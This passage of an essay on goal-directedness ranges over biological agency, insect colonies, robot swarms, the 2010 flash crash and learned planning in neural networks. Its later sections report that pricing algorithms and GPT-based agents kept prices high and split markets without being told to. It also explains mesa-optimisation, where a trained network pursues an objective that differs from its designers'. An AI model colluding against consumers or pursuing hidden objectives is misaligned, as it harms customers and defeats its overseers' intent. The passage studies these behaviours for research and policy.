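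Gap junctions are a plausible connection of this kind, since they let neighbouring cells change voltage together. But none of the three animal experiments has shown that cells take a detour in Watson's sense. The organs that overshot are not good examples, because they only passed the target and came back. A good test would be to put an obstacle between a misplaced jaw and its normal position and see whether the jaw first moves further away.

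### The case against biological agency

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency*, a critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, that talk of goals adds nothing. They define biological agency as a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that all organisms supposedly have, with or without a nervous system. In their view, an apparent goal is an adaptation. Natural selection explains why the organism has it, and experiments on its parts explain how it works.

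Wound healing is one of their examples. If biologists say only that a wound heals because the body pursues the goal of healing, they still don't know which molecules to study and can't predict when healing will fail. Biologists already explain healing by feedback among many signals, which takes it from blood clotting through inflammation to new tissue. Natural selection has tuned this feedback to values that help animals survive.

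They also think the usual signs of a goal are too easy to satisfy. Animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but nobody thinks death is their goal. A stem cell may turn into a muscle cell or die, and an observer could afterwards call either outcome its goal. The perturbation test deals with part of this objection. If we save an animal from starvation, nothing in the animal works to cause its death by another route, whereas a misplaced jaw does take another route to its usual position. The stem cell is a harder case. As with the eater, we must be able to use the supposed goal to predict the result of a new disturbance.

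When food runs short, bacteria can switch from digesting one sugar to digesting another. Some writers call this a choice, but DiFrisco and Gawne prefer "multistability", a term that also describes chemical reactions and heated fluids that flip between patterns. The idea applies directly to flatworms, and the Tufts thesis uses it for two-headed ones, so the two sides roughly agree on the facts, at least in this case.

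DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the argument that minds must have evolved gradually and so must exist to a small degree in cells. Birds evolved flight gradually, but that doesn't mean their wingless ancestors could fly a little. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used for human behaviour, and that applying it throughout biology risks implying that all living things have some hidden self-awareness. He and Gawne challenge their opponents to show concretely what the idea can do for research that existing explanations can't do better.

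### The replies

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball objects that the critique is too broad. He agrees that anyone who says mechanisms or natural selection can't explain agency needs very strong evidence. Levin and Resnik make no such claim. They accept that every case of goal-directed activity has a physical mechanism, and that selection alone may explain many adaptations. They even allow that some simple regulation, such as keeping a body's internal conditions steady, might be best explained without mentioning agency.

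Selection and goals answer different questions, so they are not really rivals. A designer explains why a house has a thermostat, but we open a window to test whether it still regulates the temperature. Selection can explain why flatworms are good at repair without letting us predict what a particular worm will do after a disturbance that its ancestors never met. Levin and Resnik give the example of worms kept in barium, which disrupts the movement of potassium in their cells. The worms' heads quickly degenerate, and the worms then change the activity of a handful of genes and grow new heads that tolerate barium. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that selection produced a general response to stress that happens to work against barium. To choose between the explanations, we would need to know how the worm comes to change the activity of those particular genes.

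In the second part of their article, Levin and Resnik answer several similar objections without citing DiFrisco and Gawne. Since chemistry can explain any result afterwards, they prefer to judge a way of thinking by the new results it leads to. They say their examples came from applying the tools of behavioural science to cells. They add that such fruitfulness becomes clear only over decades, so they offer efficiency of control as a quicker sign.

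The tadpole experiment gives this reply some support. Levin writes that it began from the hypothesis that tadpoles rearrange their faces through an intelligent process rather than a hardwired one. This led to a risky prediction, which mostly came true. Yet Vandenberg and colleagues introduced the work more conventionally in 2012, as a study of how embryos adjust to disturbances and monitor themselves. A biologist who thought only about feedback could have planned the same experiment. The three main experiments all come from Levin and his collaborators, so they can't show how often other biologists would have found the same things by other means.

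Bourrat and Barron find it useful to talk about goals even for things that have no goals of their own, but they warn against "teleophilia", the habit of seeing goals everywhere. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, so they missed that the workers collectively control her. Bourrat and Barron's test for whether something has its own goals is whether it can survive after being moved at random. Tissues and organs mostly fail this test, so by that standard a correct face is a goal of the tadpole and not of its jaw.

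### Experiments that could favour either side

More examples of repair won't settle the dispute. If a regrowing frog leg passed the nine-month cutting test, it would have a goal in the minimal sense used here, but DiFrisco and Gawne could accept the result and still call it evolved feedback. They doubt that the word "goal" leads to better experiments, and testing that doubt requires comparing methods.

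Flatworms would suit such a comparison. If the voltage pattern is a stored description of the body, researchers who learned its code should be able to specify a form that no flatworm builds, such as a body with new proportions, and the worm should rebuild that form after later cuts. If the pattern is a switch, researchers should only be able to choose from a short list of forms that the worm's feedback already allows. The results so far, which are worms with two heads, no head, or a head like that of another species, look more like choices from a list. Producing a new form that researchers had specified would be strong evidence for a stored target that they can edit. Repeated failures to do so, along with a feedback model that predicted every form on the list, would favour DiFrisco and Gawne's view.

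Feedback models can include set points too, in which case the two sides may be describing the same model in different words. Training therefore offers a more direct test of Levin's approach. Levin and Resnik propose using rewards and repeated pairings of stimuli to steer tissues towards outcomes too complex to control molecule by molecule. Suppose researchers repeatedly gave a tissue a harmless chemical just before a drug that promotes regrowth, and later gave the chemical alone. A comparison group would get the same amounts of both at unrelated times. If only the trained tissue regrew, and training achieved a result that the best molecular treatments could not, this would meet the challenge to show what the agency view can do. If the trained tissue did no better than the comparison group, or if direct changes to voltage and genes worked just as well with less effort, the psychological vocabulary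 would have added nothing in this case.

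## Ant and termite colonies, and robots modelled on them

Researchers can take an ant out of its colony and give it the same choice that they give the whole colony. This is much harder to do with the cells of a tadpole's jaw, so colonies are useful for studying what a group can do that its members can't. The queen of an ant or termite colony lays eggs but doesn't direct the colony's work, and neither does any other member.

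### Building by reacting to earlier work

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé watched termites build and in 1959 coined the word "stigmergy" for coordination through traces left in the environment. A worker picks up a pellet of soil, wets it with saliva and puts it down. The first pellets are scattered, but workers are more likely to add a pellet where others already lie, so a spot that gets a few by chance attracts more and grows into a pillar. When two pillars stand close together, workers build the tops towards each other until they form an arch. Each worker reacts to whatever is already there, so the workers don't need to meet or remember what they have done.

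Small differences between heaps can grow quickly in this way. Suppose the chance that a heap gets the next pellet is proportional to the square of its size. A heap of six pellets beside a heap of three then has a 36/45, or 80%, chance of getting the next one, although it is only twice as big. In a review of collective animal behaviour, Sumpter describes the broader idea that repeated interactions between animals and their surroundings can explain termite mounds and ant trails without assuming that the individual animals are complicated.

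Biologists still disagree about which traces guide termites' building. Many have assumed that the saliva contains a scent that prompts termites to add more pellets, but Calovi and colleagues (2019) found in *Surface Curvature Guides Early Construction Activity in Mound-Building Termites* that the curve of the surface predicted where termites started work.

Stigmergy is only a method of coordination, and it could produce a pattern even if the colony had no goal. Termites do plug holes broken in their mound, which suggests that they are working towards a goal, perhaps the shape of the wall or the condition of the air inside. To find out which, an experimenter could immediately cover a new hole with glass, so that the wall is still damaged but no air gets through. If the termites ignored the hole, the air would be the better guess.

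### How an ant colony chooses a nest

*Temnothorax* ants live in fragile places such as hollow acorns and cracks in rock, and often have to move. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how they do it. After something damages the nest, scouts look for another. A scout that finds a suitable site returns and leads a single nestmate there in what is called a tandem run. The nestmate inspects the site for itself and may then recruit others. Ants recruit faster to better sites, so the number of ants there grows faster. Once a site holds enough ants (a quorum), the scouts stop leading nestmates one at a time and start carrying them, along with the brood. Carrying is much quicker, and the whole colony soon moves.

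According to *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025), the ants detect a quorum by how often they run into other ants inside the new nest, so they don't have to count each other.

The colony moves to the first site where the number of ants reaches a quorum. Suppose the quorum is 16, and the number of ants doubles every 10 minutes at a good site and every 20 minutes at a poor one. If one scout finds each site at the same moment, the good site has 16 ants after 40 minutes, when the poor one has only four. The good site also reaches the quorum first if its scout finds it less than 40 minutes later than the poor one. If the delay is longer, the colony moves to the poor site.

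An ant may not need to compare the sites. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) models ants that recruit to a site if its quality exceeds a threshold, and otherwise keep searching. This rule was enough to reproduce the colonies' choices. It also helps to explain an experiment in which Robinson's team fitted ants with radio tags. The University of Bristol reports that the colonies chose a good nest over a poor one even though the good one was nine times further away, and that very few ants had compared the two. Under the threshold rule, many scouts reject the nearby nest and keep searching, so some of them reach the distant one.

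Another experiment gave colonies a choice between a nest that was always mediocre and one that alternated between good and poor while they were choosing. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* reports that colonies reached a quorum within three hours in 44 of 60 trials. They chose the alternating nest with a probability of 0.81 when it was good for three-quarters of the time, 0.48 when it was good for half, and 0.33 when it was good for a quarter. Only the difference between the first and last figures was statistically significant, but the trend is what we would expect if colonies choose the nest that is better on average, rather than just reacting to what their first scouts found.

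### Colonies against single ants

Shoppers sometimes change their minds between two products when a shop adds a third that nobody would want. Economists consider this "decoy effect" irrational, because an option that we reject shouldn't change how we rank the others. Researchers tested for it in ants, which like nests with dark interiors and narrow entrances, by offering them a darker nest A and a nest B with a narrower entrance. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that 26 colonies split about equally between A and B. The colonies' preferences didn't change when the researchers added decoys, such as a nest that resembled B but was even brighter.

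Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave this kind of choice to isolated ants as well as whole colonies. The colonies were again consistent, but the isolated ants switched their preference depending on which decoy they had seen. According to *Collective Intelligence and Neurodynamics* (2023), a decoy made them prefer whichever option it resembled, A or B.

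Averaging out individual ants' mistakes can't explain this result, because it would make a shared bias worse. Suppose a lone ant picks the better of two similar nests 60% of the time. A majority vote of 25 such ants, each judging independently, would be right about 85% of the time. But if a decoy made each ant pick B 60% of the time, the same vote would pick B about 85% of the time. A more likely explanation is that most ants in a colony see only one site, so they can't compare other nests with the decoy.

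The same division of labour helps when there are many options. Science News describes a test with eight nests, four good and four poor. Lone ants ended up in a good nest 50% of the time, no better than chance. Whole colonies did better, with each ant visiting only one or two nests.

Ant colonies don't always choose better than single ants. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) gave colonies and single ants a choice between two nests. Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, explains that one nest was always dark and the researchers could adjust the light in the other. When the two were almost equally dark, colonies picked the darker one more often than single ants did. When the second nest was brightly lit, single ants picked the dark one 90% of the time and colonies only 80%.

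A single ant visits both nests, so it is unlikely to miss a large difference between them. A colony can still choose the worse nest, because the ants that happen to find the bright nest early may reach a quorum there before others recruit enough nestmates to the dark one. This happens in the race above when the poor site has a long enough head start. In a mathematical model by Sasaki and colleagues, the same positive feedback combines many ants' information when the difference is small and can lock the colony into a bad choice when the difference is large.

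Differences in speed also suggest that colonies choose between nests through a race, while single ants compare them. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises earlier work showing that single ants take longer to move when two nests are similar, whereas colonies take less time. Comparing similar things is slow, but a race between two fast runners usually finishes sooner than a race between a fast runner and a slow one, because either fast runner can win.

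The single ants in these experiments were in an unusual position because, as *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* points out, workers rarely decide anything without their colony and did not evolve to succeed alone. Colonies also have biases. *Collective Intelligence and Neurodynamics* reports that colonies that have seen a mediocre nest before they need to move may later avoid it and choose a worse, unfamiliar one. Spreading a decision over many parts doesn't guarantee consistency either. A slime mould has no brain and also decides in a distributed way, but *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that its preference between two foods changes when researchers add a third.

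When choosing a nest, an ant colony does seem to be a collective agent, because we predict its choice better from its own goal than from its members' goals. If Robinson and colleagues are right, each ant looks only for a nest that is good enough, while the colony tends to end up in the best one available. Someone who knew only the preferences of isolated ants would also wrongly predict that a decoy would sway the colony. But the colony's goal isn't very different from its members' goals, since a lone ant also tries to find a dark nest. The colony differs mainly in how well it does this, and it does worse than a lone ant when the choice is easy.

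### Robots that build to order

Termites inspired Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014) to work on the reverse problem of finding simple rules that will produce a given structure. In *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, they describe small wheeled robots that carry bricks and climb over what they have built. A person chooses a target structure, and a program works out one-way routes across it and how many bricks each spot should have. The robots get these "traffic rules" before they start.

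Each robot fetches a brick, climbs onto the structure at the entrance and follows a route. It may add its brick to a spot that still needs one if the neighbouring spots are at suitable heights. The rules prevent steps that are too high to climb and gaps that a robot can't fill, since it can't push a brick between two others. After placing its brick, the robot follows the route off the structure and fetches another. The robots don't send each other messages, but they affect each other through the bricks they leave, as in stigmergy, and by getting in each other's way. Werfel and colleagues proved that the rules produce the chosen structure, and demonstrated the method with three real robots.

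The person who chose the structure set the goal. Each robot stores the required heights, so the swarm contains the plan, but no robot can sense the whole structure or track how much of it is finished.

One way to test whether the swarm pursues this goal or only carries out instructions is to remove some robots. The remaining robots take longer but still finish the job, because none of them depends on a particular partner. A robot that broke down on a narrow route would be worse than a missing one, since it could block the rest.

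Removing bricks is a more informative test. In simple cases, at least, we can work out from the robots' rules what should happen. If someone takes the last brick from the end of a row, the next robot finds a spot with too few bricks and fills it, as it would have the first time. A swarm that delivered a fixed sequence of bricks to a fixed sequence of places would leave the hole. But if someone pulls out a brick that has neighbours on both sides, the robots can't replace it, because they would first have to remove a neighbour and their rules don't include removing bricks. The swarm therefore has a goal in the minimal sense used here, but can reach it only from some starting points. It can't delay gratification by undoing good work to repair a fault.

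The robots also wouldn't adapt if we replaced their bricks with ones too tall to climb. As with the thermostat, the swarm would probably pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test only if we counted its designers as part of the system.

### Ants that circle until they die

Army ants are almost blind and find their way by following the scent that other ants leave on the ground. This usually keeps a raiding column together. But if a group loses the main column and the ants at its front come across the group's own trail, they may follow it. The group then walks in a circle, called an ant mill, and every lap makes the scent stronger. William Beebe, an American naturalist, described an ant mill about 370 metres round in *Edge of the Jungle* (1921). Each ant took two and a half hours to complete a lap, and many died of exhaustion.

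Trails, termite pillars and quorums all depend on positive feedback, in which more ants or more pellets attract still more. The feedback doesn't ensure that the result is useful. An ant mill, in which ants follow one another's scent in a circle, may close up again after someone removes a few ants, which can make it look goal-directed. A better test would be to wipe away part of the trail and lead the front ants back to their colony. If circling were a goal, they should leave and start circling again, but they seem far more likely to stay. The mill lasts only because no scent trail leads the ants out of it.

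### Why a colony usually has one purpose

Mills are rare because natural selection has shaped the ants' rules. Colonies that often circled to death or moved into bad nests left fewer descendants, so the rules that survive mostly produce good results for the colony. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2018) argues that this justifies treating a living thing as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to a single overall goal. In an organism, this goal is usually to survive and reproduce. A group can have this unity if selection between groups shapes it and its members have little opportunity to gain at each other's expense.

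Inside Science quotes the computer scientist James Marshall, who compares colonies to bodies and says "the interests of individuals are the same as the interests of the group." This is nearly true of choosing a nest, since all the ants have to live in it, but less true of reproduction. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker passes on half of her genes to a son but shares only a quarter of them with a brother, so by this measure she does better by laying her own eggs than by raising the queen's sons.

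The other workers have a reason to stop her. If the queen has mated with *n* males in equal shares, the average proportion of a worker's genes found in another worker's son is:

1/8 + 1/(4*n*)

A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 0.375 if the queen mated with one male, which is more than her relatedness of 0.25 to a brother. If the queen mated with ten males, it is only 0.15. Queens usually mate with many males, so a worker does best if the other workers raise the queen's sons instead of their own. Ratnieks (1988) set out this argument in *Reproductive Harmony via Mutual Policing by Workers in Eusocial Hymenoptera*, and honeybee workers do eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. Because of this policing, a worker gains little by laying eggs, and the colony keeps working towards one goal despite the conflict over whose sons are raised.

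The conflict becomes visible when a colony loses its queen. At first the workers try to raise a new one from a young larva, as we would predict if the colony's goal were to survive. If they fail, policing breaks down and many workers start laying eggs. The colony will die out, but the workers may leave sons. At that point, we can predict what happens better from the workers' separate interests than from any goal of the colony.

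Werfel's robots have no such conflict, because they don't reproduce and they all follow the same plan. A designer can therefore unify a group without natural selection. But a designer could also give its members incompatible aims, as in the lists that sorted in both directions at once. One question about groups of AI agents is whether their members have compatible aims.

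## Two market cases: the 2010 flash crash and pricing algorithms that learned to collude

Ants in a colony mostly share the same interests, unlike buyers and sellers in a market or competing firms. Yet the actions of traders and firms can also combine into outcomes that no participant programmed. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. In later simulations, pricing programs whose only goal was profit learned to keep prices high together. The crash was not directed at any goal, whereas the pricing programs return to high prices after a disturbance, though economists disagree about why.

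### A crash that fed on its own trading

Share prices were already falling that afternoon after bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m., the investment firm Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the firm's program targeted sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

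This rule keeps a seller's share of the market small if high volume means many people want to buy. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were buying contracts and reselling them to one another. Every resale counted as volume, so the selling program sold more in the next minute.

Suppose all other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands five times. Total volume settles at about 18,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells about 1,640 of them instead of 900 (9% of 10,000). If each contract changes hands twelve times, every 100 contracts traded lead to another 108 (100 × 0.09 × 12), and volume keeps growing until something stops it.

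According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pushed S&P 500 futures down about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200.

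According to the official report, the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, share indices that were already down over 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices rebounded almost as fast as they had fallen. The Dow Jones index had dropped nearly 1,000 points but ended the day down 348, as MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports.

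The official report put much of the blame on the selling program. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", because sellers were already struggling to find buyers before the large sale. The exchange objected that the sale was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini trading. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which in his case meant placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the next year. All of these could have contributed, and people still dispute how much each mattered.

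None of these explanations involves a target price for the market. The five-second pause was an accidental perturbation test. If the market's behaviour had been goal-directed towards a low price, the fall should have resumed after the pause, but prices rose while Waddell & Reed's program was still selling. Like the army ants' circle, the crash continued only until something interrupted the feedback. The recovery is a better candidate for goal-directed behaviour, since shares attract more buyers the further they fall below what people think they are worth.

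### A market with two pricing programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, over and over. Each unit costs 1 to make. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is:

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. From this formula, we can work out the profits per 100 customers:

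| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

When both firms charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A monopolist owning both would charge 1.92. If both charge 1.92, firm 1 can earn an extra 7.5 by undercutting its rival for one period. But if firm 2 responds and both charge 1.47 for just one period afterwards, firm 1 loses 11.4. A firm that expects this response does better by keeping its price high. Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by such a scheme of rewards and punishments.

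Each firm's program used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and reward which action pays in each situation. The program could choose from 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It kept a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. Each entry estimated the total profit from charging that price now and acting well afterwards, with later profits counting for less. After each period, the program updated the entry it had just used:

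new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best entry in the next row)

If the old entry is 600, the profit is 33.7 and the best entry in the next row is 620, the new entry is about 603. The program usually charged the price with the highest entry in the current row, but sometimes tried a random price. It did this less often over time and eventually stopped. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and couldn't send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

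### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% for competition to 100% for monopoly. Over 1,000 runs, the average was 85%, or about 32 per 100 customers in our table. Programs with no memory earned little more than the competitive profit, and so did programs that gave little weight to the future. We would expect this if the high prices depended on punishment, since a program needs memory to punish and must give weight to later profits for punishment to deter it.

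Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period and then let both follow their tables. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods, and the program that had been forced to cut its price lost money overall in more than 95% of cases.

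After a small forced price cut, both programs dropped their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be odd if the prices were just drifting back to a resting point, but makes sense as a punishment for the cut.

### Punishment, or only a way back?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and got the same pattern. Then they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price even in response to this increase, and prices generally returned to their earlier level, as before. They concede that a program strictly enforcing collusion might punish any departure from the usual prices, including an increase.

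Their next finding is stronger evidence against the punishment reading. In 914 pairs, all 225 combinations of prices eventually led to the same final prices, or to the same repeating cycle. These pairs would return after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut doesn't show that they were responding to the cut itself. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, though they took about 14 periods instead of five. A table can send prices almost anywhere on the way back, so the extra drop after a small cut is weak evidence of punishment.

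The programs also did badly against a rival designed to punish undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote one that kept its price high until the other firm undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the trained programs had undercut this rival, and they never got the high prices back.

Finally, they calculated the most profitable strategy against each program's actual partner. A single undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study, but the best long-run plan earned 17.5% more on average than the program was earning. When they trained five pairs until their behaviour was as stable as Calvano and colleagues had required, the gap was still 10.4%. The programs missed these profits because they had stopped experimenting too soon. Programs of this kind do charge high prices, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that punishment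 keeps those prices high.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which simpler learning programs also ended up charging more than the competitive price, even though they could not punish each other. One possible reason is timing. If two programs tend to cut their prices in the same periods, each records low profits at low prices and never learns how much it would earn by cutting alone. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) supports this idea, finding that programs without memory collude less easily when they change their prices at different times.

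### Slow learning, few firms and shared training

Calvano and colleagues' programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, or years if each period lasted a few minutes. Profits started to rise much earlier, though, and Q-learning is slow because it updates one entry at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced programs learned to collude much faster in some runs. In those runs, each program's strategy was the best response to the other's, so the criticism about missed profits doesn't apply there.

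Adding competitors weakened collusion. The average profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. Letting the programs choose from more prices also reduced the gain. With 100 prices, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an average price that corresponds to a gain of about 37% in the market above, while Calvano and colleagues still found 70%. The two teams trained their programs for different lengths of time, which may explain some of the difference.

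The objection about shared training is stronger. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It rose again as the programs kept learning, and they settled in less than a tenth of the time they had first taken. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before they swapped partners, and prices stayed close to the competitive level. A program trained in a simulation would probably not collude at first in a real market, but it might learn to.

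Some evidence comes from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that, in places with two competitors, margins rose when both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Better software should also help a firm that adopts it alone, so this suggests that the effect comes from the interaction between the two programs. The finding doesn't show whether the programs punish price cuts.

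### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models can set prices without being trained for a particular market, so they need neither the slow learning nor the shared practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or that its rival was a computer.

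Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. One repeated the instruction to avoid actions that undermine profit, while the other included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first produced much higher prices and almost monopoly profits. In February 2026, the team ran the first version again with GPT-5.2, a newer model. The average price in the last 50 periods was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47.

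The models sometimes wrote in their notes about avoiding a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set its next price higher by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The notes therefore influence behaviour, but concern about price wars explains only part of the high prices.

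The evidence that the models punish each other is weaker. Under the first instructions, when one model's price was 10 cents lower, its rival's next price was on average about 1 cent lower. This response is mild, and it was measured from ordinary price movements in the runs, not from forced cuts. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found another form of cooperation: models selling several products divided up the market without being told to.

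### Does the goal belong to the firm or to the pair?

The obvious goal of each Q-learning program, earning profit for its firm, is a poor guide to what the program does once trained, since it passes up a plan that would earn it 17.5% more. The prediction that the pair will return to its usual prices is right 99% of the time. The high prices mostly disappear when the partners change, so the tendency to return to them is a property of the pair.

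By the definition used here, a settled pair is therefore a collective agent, although its goal is narrow. Two things count against describing that goal as the highest joint profit. One arises when the firms have different costs. Maximising joint profit would then require the firm with lower costs to sell more and the other to sell less, but Calvano and colleagues found that the programs settled on prices that gave the less efficient firm a disproportionate share of the gain, which somewhat reduced the total.

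The other is that a trained table lists only past prices. If production costs doubled after learning had stopped, the two programs would return to the same prices as before, even if those prices had become unprofitable. The pair's target is a particular pair of prices. If the programs keep learning, the larger system of programs and learning rule is better described as aiming for high profits, since it returns to them even with new partners. Similarly, the mouse with a simple smell reflex could adapt to an altered maze only together with the process that trained it.

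Language models may be different because they haven't been trained together. In runs that paired the two versions of the instructions, both models still charged more than the competitive price. The one warned against undermining profit charged more than its rival and earned less. This suggests that the tendency to charge high prices comes partly from each model individually. A direct test would be to replace one model halfway through a run with a program that charges the competitive price, then later bring in a fresh copy of the model without the old notes. If prices recovered at once, the tendency would probably belong to the individual models, but if the two models had to raise them gradually again, it would belong more to the pair.

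### Why competition authorities struggle to recognise it

Calvano and colleagues explain that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements between firms. Investigators can look for evidence such as meetings, messages or a promise to keep prices up, but the pricing programs leave none. Regulators have mostly tolerated collusion without communication, partly because they thought people would find it very hard to achieve.

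High prices alone don't prove collusion, since high costs or strong demand could also explain them. Records of past prices show what the firms did, but not what they would have done if one had cut its price. Even if one firm did cut its price, its rival followed, and prices then recovered, that doesn't prove collusion either, because pairs of firms without a punishment strategy can behave in the same way.

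Looking for intent doesn't help much either. An investigator who read Fish and colleagues' instructions would find only ordinary business advice, although the choice between two harmless-looking versions changed prices considerably. A merchant might ask a language model whether it would collude and get a reassuring answer, as Fish and colleagues did from ChatGPT. Several merchants could then use such models in good faith and still overcharge customers.

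Authorities can copy a pricing program and experiment on it, which they can't do with the members of a human cartel. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts demand firms' pricing algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results show that such a test should include forced price rises and new partners as well as price cuts. If a program keeps learning, investigators would also need to know how it learns, because a copy of its current strategy won't show what it will do after a rival changes.

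The results also affect which remedies make sense. A court could order a firm to remove a threat of retaliation from its program, but only if the program contains such a rule. An authority could instead disrupt the coordination, for example by making firms update their prices at random times. Replacing one of the programs could also bring prices down, but perhaps only until the new pair learns to keep them high again.

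## Neural networks that learned to plan

The pricing programs chose each price by looking it up in a table, without working out what would happen next. A neural network can learn to look ahead. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes these weights in small steps to improve a score, and no programmer decides what procedure the finished network will follow. One network trained on box-pushing puzzles learned to lay out routes internally, drop those that wouldn't work and find others. Researchers have read these routes from inside the network and rewritten them to see whether its behaviour changes.

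### Mesa-optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that also searches, the paper calls that network a "mesa-optimiser" ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The network's own objective is whatever happened to lead to good scores in training, which may differ from the objective the programmers wrote.

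Being a mesa-optimiser requires more than having a goal in the minimal sense used here. A thermostat has a goal in that sense, but it isn't a mesa-optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. Whether a system is a mesa-optimiser depends on what happens inside it, so a perturbation test on its behaviour isn't enough to tell.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might produce a network that searches. Suppose training can supply a total amount *P* of optimisation, and the network will face *N* kinds of situation that each need a different response. Giving the network an amount *x* of search ability uses up *f*(*x*) of the total, and training spends the rest on preparing responses in advance. The optimisation available in each situation is then:

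(P − f(x)) / N + x

The first term shrinks as *N* grows because training divides the preparation among all the situations, but the second doesn't shrink because the network can use its whole search ability in each one. If each unit of search replaces 20 units of training, adding one unit of search means each situation loses 20/*N* and gains 1. With five situations, each loses 4 and gains 1, but with more than 20, the gain is larger than the loss.

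Search can also be simpler to store. A general method for getting through mazes takes less space to describe than every turn of one very long maze, and training tends to favour simple solutions. But searching takes time whenever the network runs, so a limit on running time favours ready-made rules. Noughts and crosses needs no search, since a few rules are enough for perfect play. Training also has to build the search procedure through small improvements, which may be impossible if a partly built one is useless.

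In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and thought it would be hard to check for. Much of the evidence has since come from a network that dates from the same year.

### Sokoban and the value of waiting

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The levels in these studies have an eight-by-eight playing area with four boxes and four targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

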